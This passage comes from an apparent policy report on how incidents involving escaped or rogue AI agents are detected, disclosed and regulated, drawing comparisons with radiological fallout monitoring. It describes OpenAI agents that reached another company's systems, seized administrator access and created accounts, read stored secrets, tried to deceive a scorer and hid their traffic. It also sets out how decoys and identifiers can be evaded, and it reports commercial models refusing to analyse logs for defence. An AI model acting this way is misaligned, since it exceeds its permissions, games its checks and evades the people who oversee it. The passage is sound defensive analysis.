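In several later cases the victim or a regulator reported an AI agent, but it is harder to say whether there was an accident. In September Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an agent had allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). On 30 October Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, said an outsider had used "offensive agentic techniques" against it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident* does not name a model or developer. In December the AI search company Perplexity reported that it had blocked an agent looking for cloud credentials. Related attacks had obtained such credentials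 at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

These look like crimes, and most of them probably are, but the intrusion at Hugging Face also looked like a crime on 16 July. Criminals can use the same models and techniques as an agent that has escaped from a test, so victims may not be able to tell the two apart from their logs. Fallout is less ambiguous, because monitors can at least use the isotopes to tell a bomb from a reactor.

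Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a larger count. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, the company's ledger listed 59 publicly reported incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12 per cent of the disclosures, about seven, gave the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the cause.

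The true delay is probably longer. By 30 October, the ledger could include an incident from 1 September only if somebody had disclosed it within 59 days. Suppose incidents were spread evenly over the period, and companies disclosed half of them after 30 days and half after 200. The ledger would then include every quick disclosure but only about 63 per cent of the slow ones, so the delays would look shorter than they were. Incidents that companies never disclose would not appear at all. By comparison, Hugging Face needed seven days from the first action it later reconstructed, and OpenAI needed twelve.

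### Accidents that stay inside

An outside victim can find an accident only if the agent reaches a system that somebody else owns. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could not have found it in its own logs.

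The takeover of the internal server in June and July is an even clearer example. It lasted more than a week, until the server failed. Without the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI might have treated the takeover as a routine fault and never disclosed it.

Even so, it left one indirect trace. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. A supplier learns from such a report that someone has found a flaw, and customers may notice the repair. But human researchers report flaws all the time, so this trace would hardly lead anyone to an AI accident. If an agent had quietly damaged its developer's own software, as in the sabotage example above, it would not have left even that trace. In those cases outsiders depend on the developer or its employees to tell them.

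### Whether logs are better evidence than fallout

Logs contain far more detail about what happened on a particular computer than air filters do about a radiological release. Hugging Face could date individual actions to the minute and recover many of the commands, whereas the teams that modelled the 2017 ruthenium release still disagree about the day it happened. Logs are also easier to link, because one stolen credential can connect two investigations with near certainty.

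This advantage mostly concerns what happened on the victim's computers. Outsiders could identify the plant that likely released the ruthenium but not what had gone wrong inside it, whereas Hugging Face knew a great deal about what had gone wrong but not who was responsible. An intruder can pass through several rented or stolen accounts, each of which replaces the sender's address with its own. A weather model can be run backwards to trace a plume towards its source because air follows physical laws, but no such law links the last computer in a chain to the first.

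Logs are also easier to lose or change than radioactive samples. A company may delete them after a few weeks to save space, an intruder may erase them, and an agent can write false entries. Nobody can alter the half-life of an isotope on a filter, and a government that wanted to hide the 2017 release would have had to remove filters from dozens of foreign laboratories. After the July intrusion, the evidence was split between Hugging Face, OpenAI, a cloud customer, the owner of a storage account and several public web services. OpenAI preserved the files in the storage account and then removed the public copies. Removing them was sensible because they contained working credentials, but it left a party under investigation in charge of evidence that outsiders could previously have examined.

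The biggest difference between a radiological release and an AI accident is who can collect the evidence. A radioactive plume passes over bystanders, so a laboratory in Milan could measure ruthenium released elsewhere. An AI agent leaves traces only on the computers it touches and the networks in between, so only the owners of those systems can record them. If those owners do not notice the traces or do not want publicity, outsiders will not find the same evidence on their own equipment. Hugging Face chose to publish within days, but a bank or a defence contractor might not.

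### What could serve as a network

One way to create bystanders is to set up decoy systems, which security companies call honeypots. They look like real servers or accounts but have no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. Decoy credentials work in the same way, because an attempt to use one alerts its owner. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts and checked them. If a tenth of all exposed credentials had been decoys, and the 14 had been a random selection, the chance that at least one would have raised an alarm is

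1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77.

However, the 14 came from a single dataset, so they were not a random selection, and decoys placed elsewhere would not have caught that agent. A capable agent might also learn to recognise decoys. Even an alarm would show only that somebody had tried the credential. OpenAI is adding decoys inside its research systems, but those alarms will go to OpenAI. Decoys that alert outsiders would have to be on networks that developers do not control.

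Sensors on internet connections are the closest equivalent to air samplers. Network operators can record which addresses exchange data, when and how much, but they usually cannot read the contents because most traffic is encrypted. The agents also exchanged commands and results through ordinary public websites, which made their traffic look like normal use. A sensor just outside a developer's network could still record traffic from a computer that is not supposed to reach the internet, but the operator would need a list of those computers to recognise it, and only the developer can supply one.

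A developer could require every agent to present a signed identifier with each request, so that a website could tell whose agent was visiting. This would help with agents that exceed their instructions but keep to their usual tools, and it might have made the visitor to the Medicare portal easier to trace. An agent that uses a stolen account would not present its identifier. The developer could instead add the identifier when traffic leaves its network, but it would be lost at the first outside computer that forwards the request. In July the agents were using such a computer before they entered Hugging Face.

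Shared incident reports already exist, but their quality varies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that uses AI to turn news articles into incident records. Its entry *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the intrusion to trials of a new mode for OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, and says it forced Hugging Face to halt experiments. OpenAI's report instead describes two models taking a security test. The entry also contradicts itself, because a note underneath says that no harm has occurred. Anyone comparing incidents using such records could easily miss that two victims had encountered the same agents.

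Unlike these databases, the Ring of Five lets laboratories ask each other about an odd result before anyone can explain it. Companies that detect an intrusion could exchange credentials, account names and server names in the same way, in coded form if necessary. The two companies made the 20 July match in one conversation once both were looking at the same credentials. They could have made it on 16 July if OpenAI had already searched its agents' files and there had been a standing channel for comparing credentials.

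Victims also need the means to analyse what they find. Hugging Face first gave its logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days. A smaller victim without computers that could run such a model might have taken much longer.

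### Legal duties to report

Whether the law requires AI developers to report an accident mostly depends on how much harm it did. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that exposes credentials and some internal data may not qualify.

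The Act also may not cover the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not apply to it, because OpenAI had not released it. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available, so a regulator could try to argue that OpenAI had to report the attack because of that model's smaller part in it. That argument would fail for an accident involving only unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable.

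California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also covers models that developers use only internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July intrusion did not. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but the company found little evidence that they tried to deceive people, so it could argue that this clause did not apply either.

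California's law also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could notify the state without waiting for the developer. But the reports are exempt from public-records law, and people outside government may learn of them only from an anonymised annual summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

Data protection law instead places the duty to report on the victim. In the European Union, an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours, whoever caused it. This usefully complements the duties on developers, and the nuclear notification convention has no equivalent. But the duty applies only if personal data are involved, so it would not have covered an agent that took only software or test questions. A victim can also comply fully without finding out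 whose agent caused the breach.
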